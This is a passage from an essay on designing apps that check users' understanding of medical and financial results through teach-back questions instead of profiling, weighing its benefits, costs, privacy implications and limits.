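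The question also helps the app distinguish mistakes from values. A user who wants treatment because they dread the illness would still answer 7 or 8, and the app would have nothing to correct. A high answer isn't always a mistake, since the user may have symptoms the app doesn't know about. The app can reduce that problem by asking for a probability both before and after it gives the result, as Kovach and colleagues did with the photographs of faces. In their experiment, 98 percent of revisions either followed the AI's recommendation or left the belief unchanged, so an answer that moves the wrong way is a good sign that someone has misread the message. Asking early seems to do little harm. Dreyfuss and Hoong randomized whether specialists stated a belief before seeing the second piece of information, and found no systematic difference in their final beliefs or decisions.

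The app has to ask users what they conclude, because a user can correctly repeat "8 of the 10 who are ill test positive" and still think they are probably ill. Most of the medical studies measured recall or skill with a device, not understanding of probabilities, so they don't show how well the method would correct base-rate neglect.

#### Whom it would fail

Some people dislike the questions. *Scoping Review of Adult Emergency Department Discharge Interventions* (2025) found that teach-back improved understanding but lowered satisfaction, and patients in one study called it "condescending". The trial with 408 patients found no difference in satisfaction, so the reaction may depend on how staff ask. An app could at least ask everyone the same question, so that nobody gets it because the system has classified them as slow.

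The method also takes time. According to *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* (2022), only 17 percent of hospital residents in one survey routinely asked patients to explain their discharge plans. Software can ask every time, but busy users may skip the question or type any number to get past it, and then it won't help them. It would be reasonable to ask only when a mistake could be serious.

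#### Is this still profiling?

An app that collects evidence of how a particular person reasons and uses it to decide what to tell them is profiling that person, even if only for a minute or two. The EU's legal definition of profiling has no minimum duration, so it could cover an estimate that the app deletes at the end of the conversation. Deleting the estimate still prevents later theft and reuse, and means a mistake in it can't affect how another service treats the user.

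Asking users directly doesn't prevent misuse during the conversation. The clinic that earns a fee for each treatment could ask patients the same question and mention the marker test only to those who were about to decline. It wouldn't need a stored profile, because the patient's own answer would be more accurate than any profile it could buy. This kind of check is therefore safe only in a system that acts in the user's interest.

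### When none of these is enough

Some facts matter only because of something in the user's history. A warning that two drugs are dangerous together is vital to someone who takes both and useless to most other people. If the user doesn't mention the second drug, the app can't discover the danger by changing the format or asking about the first. It needs a list of the user's medicines, which is sensitive but reveals nothing about how they reason.

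Long treatments are also difficult because an app that deletes its records has to detect a user's recurring mistakes afresh each time. Someone learning to adjust their own insulin, for example, may make the same mistake every few weeks. A note that the user keeps and can edit would solve much of this, but it is a small stored profile. Other users will still misread a result after several explanations. If the decision is serious, they need a person to go through it with them.

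Choosing without a profile is hardest when the system can send only one message, users cannot reply, and the same fact helps some people but badly harms others. If the savings app could send only one short text message, it could not layer the information or check what people had understood. Telling everyone about past growth would hurt a fifth of its users, while telling everyone about the fee would deprive the rest of most of the benefit. An accurate profile would solve the problem, but a weak one would barely help. If it classified each type of user correctly 60 percent of the time, the average benefit would rise from 2 to 2.04, and two in five of the users who overreact would still get the message that harms them.
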